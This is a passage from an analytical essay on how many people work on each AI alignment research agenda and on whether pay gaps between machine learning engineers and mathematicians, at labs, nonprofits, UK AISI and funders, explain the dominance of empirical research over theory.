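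The same rule counts some theorists as empirical researchers. UK AISI's 50 FTEs all count as evaluations, yet Arb estimates that 5 to 10 FTEs work on asymptotic guarantees, an agenda the institute funds and largely staffs. Timaeus, with 8 FTEs, counts as an interpretability group but builds on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that uses geometry to study how learning systems settle on solutions. Simplex, with 2, applies mathematical ideas from physics to networks' internal representations. If all these people were theorists, theory and formal methods would have up to 33 FTEs instead of 13, against about 349 in empirical research. The ratio of empirical to theoretical FTEs would fall from 28:1 to about 11:1.

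It is therefore quite possible that there are three times as many theorists as the 13 FTEs McAleese counted. Even if he also counted three times too many empirical researchers, which is much less likely given how many people he seems to have missed, there would still be 123 of them to 39 theorists. The result is the same for social science, which also starts from 13 FTEs.

We can be much less confident about formal methods. McAleese counts one FTE for provably safe AI, at ARIA, but he included only the agency's own staff, and ARIA pays researchers at universities and companies to do the work. Arb's estimate for guaranteed-safe AI is 10 to 100, so the agenda could be anywhere from the size of the small theoretical agendas to the size of sparse coding, one of the most popular kinds of interpretability. Any argument about why so few formal methods researchers work on AI safety therefore has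 to allow for the possibility that quite a lot do.

Arb's numbers have other weaknesses. Its team spent about two hours on each agenda, doesn't specialise in most of them, and doesn't explain how it estimated FTEs. A reader found that three paper titles and a critique in the entry for the company AE Studio were invented, apparently by a language model. Arb has corrected the entry, and about 50 researchers reviewed parts of the report in their own fields, but the mistake is a reason to be cautious about the less prominent entries.

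Arb's search may also have missed people outside computer science. According to its *Methodology* page, Arb collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, along with papers by about 120 known safety researchers and posts from two online forums. An economist who studies how to control an agent with hidden information, or a logician who verifies software, might never use those terms. Arb admits that it mostly captures work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about, so it probably undercounts new theoretical agendas.

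McAleese's data also can't show whether theory's share of the field has changed. He assumes that each organisation has always had its present size, so his model counts 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. His figure of 21 per cent annual growth in technical FTEs depends on this assumption, as would any figure for growth by agenda.

### Counts since 2025

No newer headcount seems to exist. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, whose author collected material on hiring in April 2026, lists a reliable count for 2026 as missing information. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, gives an estimate of 400 people, with a wide 90 per cent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research.

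The field has probably grown a good deal since late 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, several times McAleese's figure of 604 for the entire technical workforce. Most fellowships are short training programmes, and nobody knows how many fellows from the less prestigious ones stay in the field. If only one in ten fellows took a full-time technical job, the field would gain 200 to 250 people, at least a third of McAleese's figure.

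Growth on that scale could change the small counts by a much larger percentage than the large ones. If 20 of the 60 grants from UK AISI's Alignment Project each paid for one full-time theorist who is in neither count, theory would more than double from McAleese's 13, while 20 more evaluation researchers would add only a fifth to his figure for evaluations. The counts are therefore weaker evidence of the size of any particular theoretical agenda today than of empirical research having far more people than theory in 2025.

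### What alignment researchers studied

An agenda's label doesn't show which disciplines its staff trained in. Arb's review lists the philosopher David Chalmers under interpretability, for a paper on identifying what a model believes or wants. It lists two other philosophers, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, under the agenda of writing descriptions of how models should behave, for which Arb has no headcount. Some mathematicians and physicists probably work on interpretability too, at Timaeus and Simplex for example, and they may have learned enough machine learning to get the kind of outside job offers engineers get.

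Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of alignment researchers' degrees. Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* reports interviews with a small group of researchers, all of whom had studied at least one STEM subject at university, most commonly computer science or mathematics. Nonlinear warns that the group wasn't a random sample, and the guide is for people who want to enter technical research, so the interviewees were unlikely to include many social scientists.

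The largest survey of the field, reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, covers other characteristics. About 125 alignment researchers answered it in 2024. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, most respondents were under 30, and about 40 per cent had been in the field for at least two years. In written answers, some respondents wanted more people from psychology, neuroscience, law and philosophy, and one complained that computer scientists dominate alignment. That complaint fits the headcounts, but it is one person's impression. AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through two online forums that academics outside the AI safety community rarely read.

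AE Studio also asked which research directions looked promising. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by other work on current models, and least enthusiastic about theory, including provably safe systems. The headcounts follow nearly the same order, so researchers may be working on what they think is best, in which case there is little skew in staffing.

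But people who thought theory was promising and couldn't get a job in it wouldn't have been in the sample, or may have moved to interpretability and changed their minds. Respondents also thought that existing research covers the possible approaches poorly, which suggests they weren't content with where everyone works. AE Studio suspects that researchers like evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige. Its survey didn't test this explanation, and the company has an interest in it because it pursues neglected approaches.

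### People in jobs and people missing from them

A headcount includes only filled jobs. An agenda with three researchers could have ten vacancies that mathematicians keep turning down because of the salary, or no vacancies and a hundred applicants. Both situations would produce the same row in McAleese's table or Arb's. Telling them apart requires knowing how many jobs employers advertised, what pay they offered, and why candidates refused.

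The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was for many years the best-known centre for agent foundations. McAleese records 10 FTEs for its technical research, which ended in 2024, and 5 FTEs for its advocacy, which he dates from the same year. The end of MIRI's research cut the agenda's staff by more than half, from 18 FTEs to 8. His table doesn't show why the research ended, so it can't be used to distinguish researchers leaving for better-paid work from MIRI losing confidence in the research.

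## How could a pay gap change which agendas are staffed?

Pay could change who works on which alignment agenda in four ways. It affects how many people a funder can afford, whether candidates accept job offers, which skills employers look for, and what students choose to learn. These effects can work against each other.

### The funder's budget

A funder might have $10 million a year for salaries, in a market where an engineer costs $400,000 and a mathematician $200,000. (The figures in this and the worked examples below are invented.) How she divides the money depends on how readily one discipline's work can replace the other's. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of mathematicians to engineers rises when engineers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to mathematicians.

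If the two disciplines are equally useful, so that the funder would hire the same number of each at equal pay, her choice follows the formula

L₁/L₂ = (w₂/w₁)^σ

where L₁ is the number of engineers and w₁ their pay, and L₂ and w₂ are the same quantities for mathematicians. The formula assumes that she gets the most research she can for her money. If an extra dollar achieved more when she spent it on mathematicians, she would keep moving money to them until the difference disappeared.

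| σ | Engineers | Mathematicians | Mathematicians' share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 15 | about 21 | 41% |
| 1 | 12.5 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | about 8 | about 33 | 67% |

At equal pay, each discipline would get half the posts and half the money. Because mathematicians are paid less, they get more than half the posts whenever σ is above 0, but more than half the money only if σ is above 1. With σ = 0.5, the funder hires more mathematicians than engineers but spends more on engineers.

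Higher pay for engineers can also reduce the number of mathematicians hired. If engineers cost only $200,000, the funder would hire 25 of each. If that cost doubles, she still hires 25 mathematicians when σ is 1, and 33 when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, she hires only 21, because she needs engineers enough to spend some of the mathematicians' money on them.

Nobody seems to have estimated σ for alignment research, and it probably depends on what the funder is choosing between. Within one interpretability project, a mathematician who can't run experiments on a model is a poor replacement for an engineer, so σ is close to 0. A funder can more easily substitute a whole learning theory team for an interpretability team, provided she thinks both could reduce the same risk.

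If funders thought the two disciplines equally useful, no value of σ would produce a field dominated by engineers. McAleese counted about 28 people in empirical research for each one in theory or formal methods. If we treat them as engineers and mathematicians, and engineers cost twice as much, the same funders would have chosen 28 × 2^σ engineers per mathematician at equal pay, or about 56 if σ is 1. The budget effect therefore makes the small number of theorists harder to explain, since it implies that funders value theory even less than we would infer from the headcount.

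The formula also assumes that funders create posts when talent is cheap, which doesn't always happen. *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes (Williams, 2015), describes research by the economists Borjas and Doran on the emigration of more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, many to the United States, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Unemployment among new mathematics PhDs in North America rose sharply at the same time. American mathematicians whose fields overlapped most with Soviet mathematics later published less than their colleagues in other fields. Universities evidently didn't create enough posts to employ the extra mathematicians, and alignment funders might not create enough either if they decide in advance how many theorists to support.

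### Self-selection

A funder who wants mathematicians still has to persuade them to take the job. In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy imagined a village where people choose to hunt or fish depending on which would earn them more. For alignment jobs, we also have to count how much pay a person would give up because she values the work itself. She joins if that amount is larger than the pay cut.

Suppose the amount of pay candidates would give up follows an exponential distribution, so that most would give up fairly little and a few would give up a great deal. If the average amount is m, the share of candidates who accept a pay cut of c is e^(−c/m). With an average of $100,000, all candidates would join if there were no pay cut, 37 per cent would accept a cut of $100,000, and 5 per cent would accept a cut of $300,000.

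The size of the pay cut can therefore matter more than the number of qualified people. If 1,000 engineers faced the $300,000 cut and 200 mathematicians faced the $100,000 cut, about 50 engineers and 74 mathematicians would join. If the cuts were swapped, 368 engineers and 10 mathematicians would join. The better-paid discipline can face the smaller cut, for example when engineers move to an alignment team within a frontier lab and mathematicians leave trading firms for nonprofits.

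The exact percentages depend on the distribution. If the largest pay cut each candidate would accept were spread evenly from zero to $200,000, the average would still be $100,000, but half the candidates would accept a $100,000 cut and nobody would accept a $300,000 cut. People in one discipline may also care more about alignment than people in another, which would raise their average.

In this model, raising salaries brings in more people but costs more than the new recruits' pay. Suppose 100 engineers have outside offers of $500,000 and a nonprofit pays $400,000, so 37 of them join. If the nonprofit raises the salary to $410,000, about four more join. Its pay bill rises by nearly $2 million, or roughly $500,000 per new engineer, because the first 37 get the raise too. Lehr, who studied inventors at American listed companies, argues that this kind of effect leads large employers in particular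 to hire fewer inventors than they otherwise would.

An engineer who joins a nonprofit can also give up more than the difference in salary. *Considerations on Compensation*, a forum post by a software engineer about pay at nonprofits, argues that most software jobs at these organisations do little for an engineer's later career, so she could lose much more in future earnings than in the immediate pay cut. The post makes an exception for organisations that do large-scale machine learning research, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because other technology companies value that experience. An engineer who cares about future earnings therefore has a reason to choose a lab even if a nonprofit matches its salary.

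According to the post, more money probably wouldn't win over people who already know about a cause and don't think it's worth working on. In the exponential model, these people would join once the pay cut reached zero, so if the post is right, the model exaggerates the effect of closing the last part of the gap. But the post also suggests that salaries as high as those at big technology companies would spread word of nonprofits among engineers who had never heard of them.

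A low salary also selects for commitment. In the exponential example, people who accept a $300,000 cut value the work at $400,000 on average, compared with $100,000 for those who join when there is no cut. *Considerations on Compensation* acknowledges that better pay could attract candidates who only pretend to share the mission, but says employers can manage the problem. However, people with the best outside offers face the largest cuts, so employers that use low pay to screen candidates may lose the most skilled along with the least committed.

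### What scientists pay for freedom

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) gives evidence that researchers accept lower pay for work they prefer. Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates, mostly postdocs, who were looking for permanent research jobs. His main sample covered 166 job offers to 66 people. The jobs differed in whether researchers could publish their results and continue their own projects.

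Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist and found that jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25 per cent less. The average offer was a little over $60,000, so the difference was roughly $15,000 a year. When he didn't account for differences in ability between scientists, salary had almost no relationship with permission to publish, because more able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which hides the trade-off.

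Stern's model explains why the discount might understate how much scientists care. Employers may profit from letting researchers publish, for instance because those researchers hear about discoveries earlier, and may share the gain with them. In the simplified form that Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, uses in lecture slides, a scientist's wage is

w = γ + γ(φβ − α)S

where γ is her ability, and S is 1 if the job gives her scientific freedom and 0 if it doesn't. The taste for freedom is α, the employer's gain from it is β, and φ is the share of that gain she captures in bargaining. Suppose a scientist values freedom at 40 per cent of her basic wage, her employer gains 30 per cent, and she captures half the gain. Her pay falls by 25 per cent, although she would have accepted a fall of 40 per cent.

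The estimate is shaky because more than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, so the comparison depends on perhaps a dozen jobs that didn't. The discount was smaller and only marginally significant when Stern excluded academic jobs. According to Williams's notes, the version Stern published in 2004 puts the discount at about 20 per cent. Williams also points out that scientists may accept lower pay because publications help them get better jobs later, in which case part of the discount is an investment in their careers.

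Even if Stern's 25 per cent discount is accurate, it would account for only part of some pay cuts. A new mathematics PhD who takes a university job other than a postdoc gives up 55 per cent of a typical company salary, more than twice that discount. Many mathematicians take university jobs anyway, so they may value academic life more than the biologists Stern studied valued publishing, or they may not have company offers.

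Low starting pay doesn't necessarily drive away the ablest people. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) found that in universities, abler scientists tend to choose basic research over applied research. Basic researchers there start on lower pay, but their pay grows faster. In industry, they found neither this sorting nor much difference in pay growth between basic and applied researchers. If theoretical alignment research resembles academic basic science, comparing starting salaries would make it look less attractive to good mathematicians than it is.

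### Employer demand

Frontier labs can use many alignment skills to improve their products, which could lead them to hire many engineers at high pay. Suppose a lab values the alignment work of an interpretability engineer and a theorist equally, at $300,000 a year each. The engineer's methods also help the lab fix faults in its products, which is worth another $500,000 a year. The lab would pay up to $800,000 for the engineer and up to $300,000 for the theorist. If the engineer costs $600,000 and the theorist $350,000, the lab hires only the engineer.

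In this example, the lab would hire only the engineer even if both cost $400,000, so the difference in pay isn't what keeps the theorist out. Paying theorists more wouldn't help, because there is no post for them even at the salary they command now. If the lab's revenue grows and fixing its products becomes more valuable, it will hire more engineers and bid up their pay at the same time. The agendas with the best-paid staff would then grow fastest, and someone looking at the figures could mistake the high pay for the cause.

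A related argument concerns how far research is from a product. In a 2008 model that Williams describes, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein assume that scientists like to choose their own projects and demand more pay if they can't. Their example is a drug worth $10 billion that requires ten successful stages of research. If each stage had an even chance of success, the project's value before wages would be about $5 billion at the start of the last stage, but only about $10 million at the start of the first.

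When so much depends on the last stage, a company can easily afford to pay scientists extra to stay on the task. In the first stage, wages are a much larger share of what is at stake, so it can be better to pay scientists less and let them choose their own projects, as universities do. If agent foundations is many steps from a usable method and post-training is close to one, this model would put agent foundations in universities and nonprofits at low pay and post-training in companies at high pay. The pay gap would then reflect the stage of the research and wouldn't show that either agenda was short of people.

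Competition can also push researchers towards work that earns money now. Myers's slides describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu with two technologies, one that can be sold immediately and one that may be in demand later. If someone improves the second, a competitor may overtake her before the demand arrives. She then earns nothing from her improvement, even if the competitor built on it. Researchers therefore put less effort into the second technology than would be best for society, and the shortfall grows as competition increases.

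In alignment, the second technology could be a method that only much more capable models will need. Acemoglu's argument implies that too little work would go into it even if engineers and mathematicians earned the same, because the shortfall comes from the timing of researchers' rewards. The argument applies less well to nonprofits and government funders, which can pay for research that never earns money.

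### Switching and training

High pay can also change what people learn, years before they apply for an alignment job. A student who chose machine learning over pure mathematics in 2020 because it paid better might finish her doctorate in 2026 and be able to join an alignment team without a pay cut. A survey of people who had turned down alignment jobs would miss this effect, because she left mathematics before she could apply for one as a mathematician.

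How strongly students respond to pay is uncertain. Williams cites the economist Paula Stephan, who argues that people choose scientific careers knowing little about their prospects. Training takes many years, the job market at the end of it is hard to predict, and students often choose a subject because they love it.

Getting scientists to change direction later takes a lot of money, at least in medical research. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied what happens when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offers money for research on a topic it chooses. Scientists can also apply to the NIH for funding on almost any other topic, so their choices show how much extra money it takes to draw them to the agency's topic.

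Myers compared each call for research with scientists' earlier work and estimated how much the similarity and the size of the budget affected whether they applied. He had to allow for competition, because a large budget attracts many applicants and so lowers each one's chance of winning. Otherwise, scientists would look less responsive to money than they are.

Money still had a small effect. The abstract of an early version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation, a fairly small change of topic, takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers's slides give an elasticity of about 0.1, so 10 per cent more expected funding moves a scientist's research by about 1 per cent. Similarity had a much larger effect than money. According to the American Economic Association's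 *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had an effect about 100 times as large as being at the 80th percentile.

These results are about research budgets, not salaries, in a field where changing topic can require new equipment and staff. A mathematician who works with pen and paper may need less money to switch, although she still has to learn a new literature. Myers also found that scientists who won grants through the NIH's targeted calls kept working in the new direction, and that the calls attracted more productive scientists. These benefits may outweigh the extra cost.

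Researchers sometimes describe funding as a much stronger influence. In *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, an interview study, one researcher said, "You position yourself where the funding is." Both findings could be true if scientists follow funding by slightly changing their topics or how they present them. Such small changes would be little help to an alignment funder who wants a number theorist to take up agent foundations.

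The best time to switch may also depend on career stage. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists change topic less often than others in the first 12 years of their careers, and more often after that. This is only a correlation, and people may switch early because their first topic went badly. But it fits the idea that established researchers can take risks that newcomers can't.

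The difficulty of switching fields has an advantage too. In his discussion of Acemoglu's model, Myers notes that people stuck in an unfashionable field keep it going, which is valuable if the field turns out to matter later. If everyone in agent foundations could move to interpretability without difficulty, fewer people might continue the theory.

### When money raises pay

If few people can switch into a field, new research money may go into higher pay for those already there. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US wage data and found that government research spending significantly raised scientists' and engineers' wages, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of how much research the government gets for its money may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.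 At those figures, about a quarter to a third of the apparent increase in research was higher pay.

The pattern across disciplines makes it more likely that the spending caused the raises. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999) reports that Goolsbee's data ran from 1968 to 1994, when much federal research money went to defence. Aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. Postrel writes that most of the money went into higher salaries, which is a stronger claim than Goolsbee's own summary makes. Salaries make up most research spending, but most of any extra spending doesn't necessarily go into raises.

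Goolsbee also argued that government spending crowds out private research, since companies that get no government money have to pay the higher wages too. He acknowledged that better pay could attract more people to science in the long run, but thought raising everyone's pay was an indirect way to do it.

Later studies also find that support for research raises wages. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) found that at Dutch companies from 1997 to 2004, wages rose by about 2 per cent when the share of research wages covered by a tax scheme rose by 10 per cent. In Canada, Tavakoli (2024) found that tax credits increased both research spending and wages at research-intensive companies, with the largest gains for highly skilled and long-serving staff.

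The evidence on crowding out is less favourable to Goolsbee's argument. According to ITIF (2019), an American think tank, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that 10 per cent more public spending on defence research increases private research spending by 4.3 per cent. Some of that increase could be higher wages rather than more research. Patents are a better test because they measure output. According to Myers's slides, Azoulay and colleagues found that $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more patents by companies, and that patenting in other areas didn't fall to offset this. About half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH meant to target, so funding didn't steer research very precisely.

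Alignment grants are probably too small to affect what machine learning engineers earn, because companies employ so many of them. Grants could affect pay in a speciality with only a few dozen qualified people. Suppose a funder doubles its spending on such a speciality. If 1 per cent higher pay attracts 4 per cent more researchers, the number of researchers rises by 74 per cent and their pay by 15 per cent. If it attracts only half a per cent more, the number rises by 26 per cent and pay by 59 per cent, so most of the new money would go to people already doing the work.

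### Explanations other than pay

Funders and researchers may simply believe that some agendas can succeed and others can't. Someone who thinks neural networks are too messy for useful theorems won't fund theory, even if theorists' salaries are low. If beliefs explain the staffing, people should move between agendas after research results rather than after changes in pay. For example, a surprising proof should bring people into theory, and a run of failed experiments should lead people to leave interpretability.

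Empirical researchers also get feedback faster. An experiment on a trained model may give a result within days, while a theorist can spend a year on a proof and then find that it started from the wrong definition. Young researchers often have only a few months on a fellowship to produce something that will get them a job, which gives them a reason to choose experiments. If speed matters more than pay, then even within machine learning, where outside offers are similar, agendas with quick results should grow faster than slow ones.

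Mentors are scarce in some agendas, and a small agenda can stay small for that reason alone. Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* lists a mentor in the new field and funding to branch out as two keys to switching successfully. If mentors limit growth, each agenda grows in proportion to its size. An agenda with 3 people that doubles every three years will have 12 after six years, while one that starts with 100 will have 400. The smaller agenda would remain far behind even if both paid equally well.

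Access to models and computing power could explain why so much empirical research happens inside labs. Researchers elsewhere can't examine the inner workings of the labs' unreleased models, and large experiments are expensive. Access explains the shortage of theorists less well, since people without access to a lab's models would have more reason to choose theory. Stern also didn't find that scientists accept lower pay for better equipment. Jobs with cutting-edge equipment paid more in his full sample, but that result disappeared when academic jobs were excluded.

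Hiring filters, such as Anthropic's Python interviews, could keep out mathematicians who want to join. In that case employers would be rejecting mathematicians who apply, whereas under self-selection mathematicians turn down offers because of the pay cut.

Pay can also worsen some of these other problems. If only three people can supervise a theoretical agenda and a lab hires one of them away by offering five times her salary, the agenda loses a third of its mentors. A headcount would show the loss of one researcher, but for years afterwards the agenda would also lack the newcomers she would have trained.

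### What each explanation predicts

The last column gives the likely effect of raising mathematicians' pay in alignment jobs while engineers' pay and funders' budgets stay the same.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Effect of paying mathematicians more |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's budget | When engineers become more expensive, funders hire fewer engineers per mathematician | Each budget buys fewer mathematicians |
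| Self-selection | Vacancies and refused offers are most common where pay cuts are largest | More candidates accept, and vacancies fill soon |
| Employer demand | Pay and headcount rise together in agendas whose skills improve products | Little change, because labs have few posts for theorists |
| Switching and training | Staffing follows pay after a delay of years, and new money raises pay first where few people qualify | Little change at first, more after students have trained |
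| Beliefs about success | People and money move after research results, even if pay stays the same | More applicants, but no more posts |
| Speed of feedback | Agendas with quick results grow faster, even among people with similar outside offers | Some join, but many still prefer experiments |
| Supply of mentors | Small agendas have many good applicants and few places | More applicants per place, unless the pay attracts mentors |
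| Access to models and computing power | Empirical research concentrates in labs, and spreads when outsiders get access | Little change |
| Hiring filters | Mathematicians apply and employers reject them | More applicants and more rejections |

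## Can others compete with AI companies for machine learning skills?

Some nonprofits offer machine learning researchers salaries close to those at frontier labs, but they can't offer shares, which seem to make up more than half of a typical lab researcher's pay. The British government can't match even the salaries. It still hires people who have offers from labs, so people don't choose jobs only by pay. Across the field, senior posts seem to be the hardest to fill, rather than engineering posts in general.

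### What nonprofits pay

American nonprofits must disclose in their tax returns what they pay their directors and best-paid employees. While reviewing its own salaries, MATS Research collected the 2019 to 2023 disclosures of AI safety nonprofits and other organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2023 the most common pay was about $178,000. The median was higher because of a long tail of high earners.

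The disclosures leave out most staff who earn less than $100,000, and they mix researchers with managers and operations staff. Pay for equivalent roles also varied between organisations of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR AI. MATS Research suspects the better-funded organisations paid more.

Even so, $178,000 is close to the $180,000 that new computer science PhDs expected from companies in 2024. An engineer whose best alternative was an ordinary company might have joined a nonprofit without a pay cut. An engineer with an offer from a lab would have faced a large pay cut, since Anthropic's salaries for alignment engineers started at $280,000 in April 2024, excluding shares.

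Some nonprofits now try to compete with AI companies on pay. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, offers "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page. Fortune China (2026) put Anthropic's base salaries for staff software engineers, a senior grade, at $320,000 to $405,000 in August 2026. The midpoint of the range for its alignment researchers was $425,000 that March.

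If METR paid a salary of $425,000, its matching of retirement savings, up to 8 per cent of salary, would add at most $34,000. A researcher who could earn $1 million in total at a lab would still face a pay cut of more than $540,000, nearly all of it from shares and bonuses.

METR can't match the shares Anthropic offers its employees, which have had a market price since public trading began on 19 November 2026. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day 17 per cent higher, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the beginning of 2023 the company was worth about $4 billion, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If Anthropic doubled its number of shares in between to raise money (an invented figure), $100,000 of shares given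 to an employee in early 2023 would have been worth about $22 million at the end of the first day's trading.

New recruits can't expect similar gains, since the same growth from here would make Anthropic worth more than $700 trillion. They also risk a fall in the share price. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week, though by 4 December they stood about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A cautious engineer might therefore value $500,000 of shares at less than $500,000 of salary, which would make METR's offer look somewhat better.

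The IPO could also help nonprofits. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, put Anthropic's staff at more than 2,500 in August. A researcher who already owns $20 million of shares can afford to take a large pay cut or start a nonprofit with her own money. But she has a strong reason to stay until she has received all her shares. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

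### What the British government pays

The UK AI Security Institute's salaries for technical staff are high by the standards of British public research but low compared with those at frontier labs. Its mid-2026 job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists technical salaries from £65,000 at the lowest grade to £145,000 at the highest. The institute expected to fill the job at £85,000 to £95,000, or up to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate.

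These salaries fall outside the pay framework that normally applies to the civil service's digital and data specialists. UK AISI pays a civil service base salary and adds a technical allowance that roughly doubles it. At the top grade the base is £71,525 and the allowance £73,475. The allowance is ordinary pay, but it doesn't count towards staff pensions. The institute contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to pensions, which is about £20,700 a year at the top grade. It would contribute about £42,000 if the full £145,000 counted.

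The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, offered £45,505 to £51,241 in 2026 for a research engineer in cyber defence. UK AISI expects to pay a typical hire nearly twice that. But its top salary of £145,000 (about $195,000) is less than half the midpoint of Anthropic's salary range for an alignment researcher, excluding shares.

The pay difference has grown. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of a UK AISI advert from October 2025, lists the same £145,000 ceiling. By mid-2026 the institute had raised the base by £2,755 and cut the allowance by the same amount, which slightly increased staff pensions but left total salary unchanged. Meanwhile, the midpoint of Anthropic's pay range for alignment researchers rose by almost $100,000.

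The Star describes recruitment as a challenge for the institute, but also reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they accept such a large pay cut partly because it's temporary. Someone who gives up $800,000 a year for two years loses $1.6 million, a small share of lifetime earnings if she can return to a lab afterwards. She may return at a higher salary, since the institute gives staff early access to several companies' models.

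Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who cofounded the institute, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. He called the choice "expensive" but right. Stories like his come from people who took the job, so they show that some people will accept very large pay cuts but not how many refuse.

Vacancies would be better evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page listed no open technical roles in late November 2026. If low pay were keeping most engineers away, we would expect a long list of vacancies. But the institute may have been between hiring rounds or out of money for new posts, so the lack of vacancies on a single date doesn't prove much.

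### A funder that can't fill its posts

Funders need machine learning skills too, because a technical grantmaker has to know the research well enough to choose and shape projects. Coefficient Giving has been trying to hire technical grantmakers since at least 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy.

At that time, it did not want pay to be the main reason people joined or left. It compared itself with other foundations, universities and well-paying nonprofits, and deliberately left out finance and technology companies. By default, it set salaries at the 75th percentile of a survey of large foundations, with modest increases for San Francisco and Washington.

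A former applicant objected that technical safety researchers at nonprofits earned up to about $400,000, well above Open Philanthropy's ranges. The maximum salary for Bay Area transit police, $203,000, was also higher than those ranges. Open Philanthropy replied that it was already considering the researchers' pay. It had moderately raised the advertised pay for two technical roles and planned a separate pay scale for technical staff. In effect, it accepted that technical grantmakers' outside offers come from AI safety research rather than other foundations.

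Recruitment remained difficult. In late 2025 the technical safety team had three people investigating grants and wanted three or four more, but wasn't sure that enough good candidates would apply. The team attributed this mostly to the nature of the work, because it wanted people who could succeed as researchers and most of them preferred to stay in research. Others had the right knowledge but were settled in their jobs.

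Muehlhauser described the same problem across Coefficient Giving's AI teams in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026). The organisation routinely hires fewer people than planned in each round, and had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. When a strong candidate declines an offer, it often hires nobody in their place.

The advert for that round, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, gives these starting salaries, which include a retirement contribution of up to $24,500:

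| Level | Starting pay |
|---|---|
| Senior Program Associate | $151,800–189,000 |
| Associate Program Officer | $204,500–254,000 |
| Program Officer | $225,000–280,000 |
| Senior Program Officer | $257,000–319,500 |

A machine learning researcher with a lab offer would take a large pay cut at any of these levels. But the round was mainly for generalists in policy, biosecurity and field-building. Coefficient Giving told applicants that they didn't need technical expertise, although the policy team was particularly interested in people who had it. Many suitable candidates would therefore have had much lower outside offers than engineers get, and the organisation still had too few applicants. This suggests that lab pay isn't the whole problem.

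Coefficient Giving could also afford to pay more. Each of its grantmakers is responsible for more than $10 million of grants a year on average, so an extra $100,000 in salary would cost about 1 per cent of the money she allocates. The organisation would have an obvious reason to raise salaries if doing so would reliably fill the posts, but it may believe that it wouldn't, or it may worry about how high pay looks to outsiders.

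Several readers of Muehlhauser's post thought that Coefficient Giving was creating its own talent shortage. One strongly doubted that it had fewer than ten qualified applicants for each job, and argued that an employer who rejects them over "fit" isn't short of talent. Another pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits people for a month or two to give away millions of dollars. If those people can do the work, he reasoned, Coefficient Giving should be able to find similar ones.

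Muehlhauser replied that temporary grantmakers mostly respond to applications, whereas his new hires would spend much of their time working out which organisations are missing and finding founders for them. This work takes longer and requires more knowledge of the field. The distinction is plausible, but it also confirms that the shortage depends partly on the kind of grantmaking an employer chooses to do.

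Staff also disagreed about how much experience grantmakers needed. Muehlhauser's colleague Julian Hazell had earlier told a reader that they should be relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Muehlhauser said that many had joined straight from university and done well, but that the organisation could take on only so many of them without more managers. Hazell then agreed that juniors could do the job and that the shortage of senior people limited the organisation more.

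Higher pay might still help to attract those senior people. But we lack a record of how many candidates turned down offers from Coefficient Giving and what they did instead. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of pay from the effects of a demanding selection process and a job that many researchers don't want.

The shortage can directly affect which research agendas get funded. One of the funder's technical grantmakers worked mostly on mathematical theory before he joined. He took over grants for interpretability and theory, and a colleague believes the funder would have made fewer and worse grants in those areas without him. A funder that can't recruit someone who understands an agenda may therefore fund little of it, even when the researchers who work on it are cheap.

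### Where researchers go

According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 80 per cent of the 446 people who had been through MATS Research's programme worked in AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent had cofounded a start-up. These figures combine labs with nonprofits and governments, so they don't show which of these employers hired the most people.

MATS asked alumni more directly in late 2025. In most cohorts, 50 to 80 per cent or more of respondents said they worked at an AI safety nonprofit or company. But only 123 people answered, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

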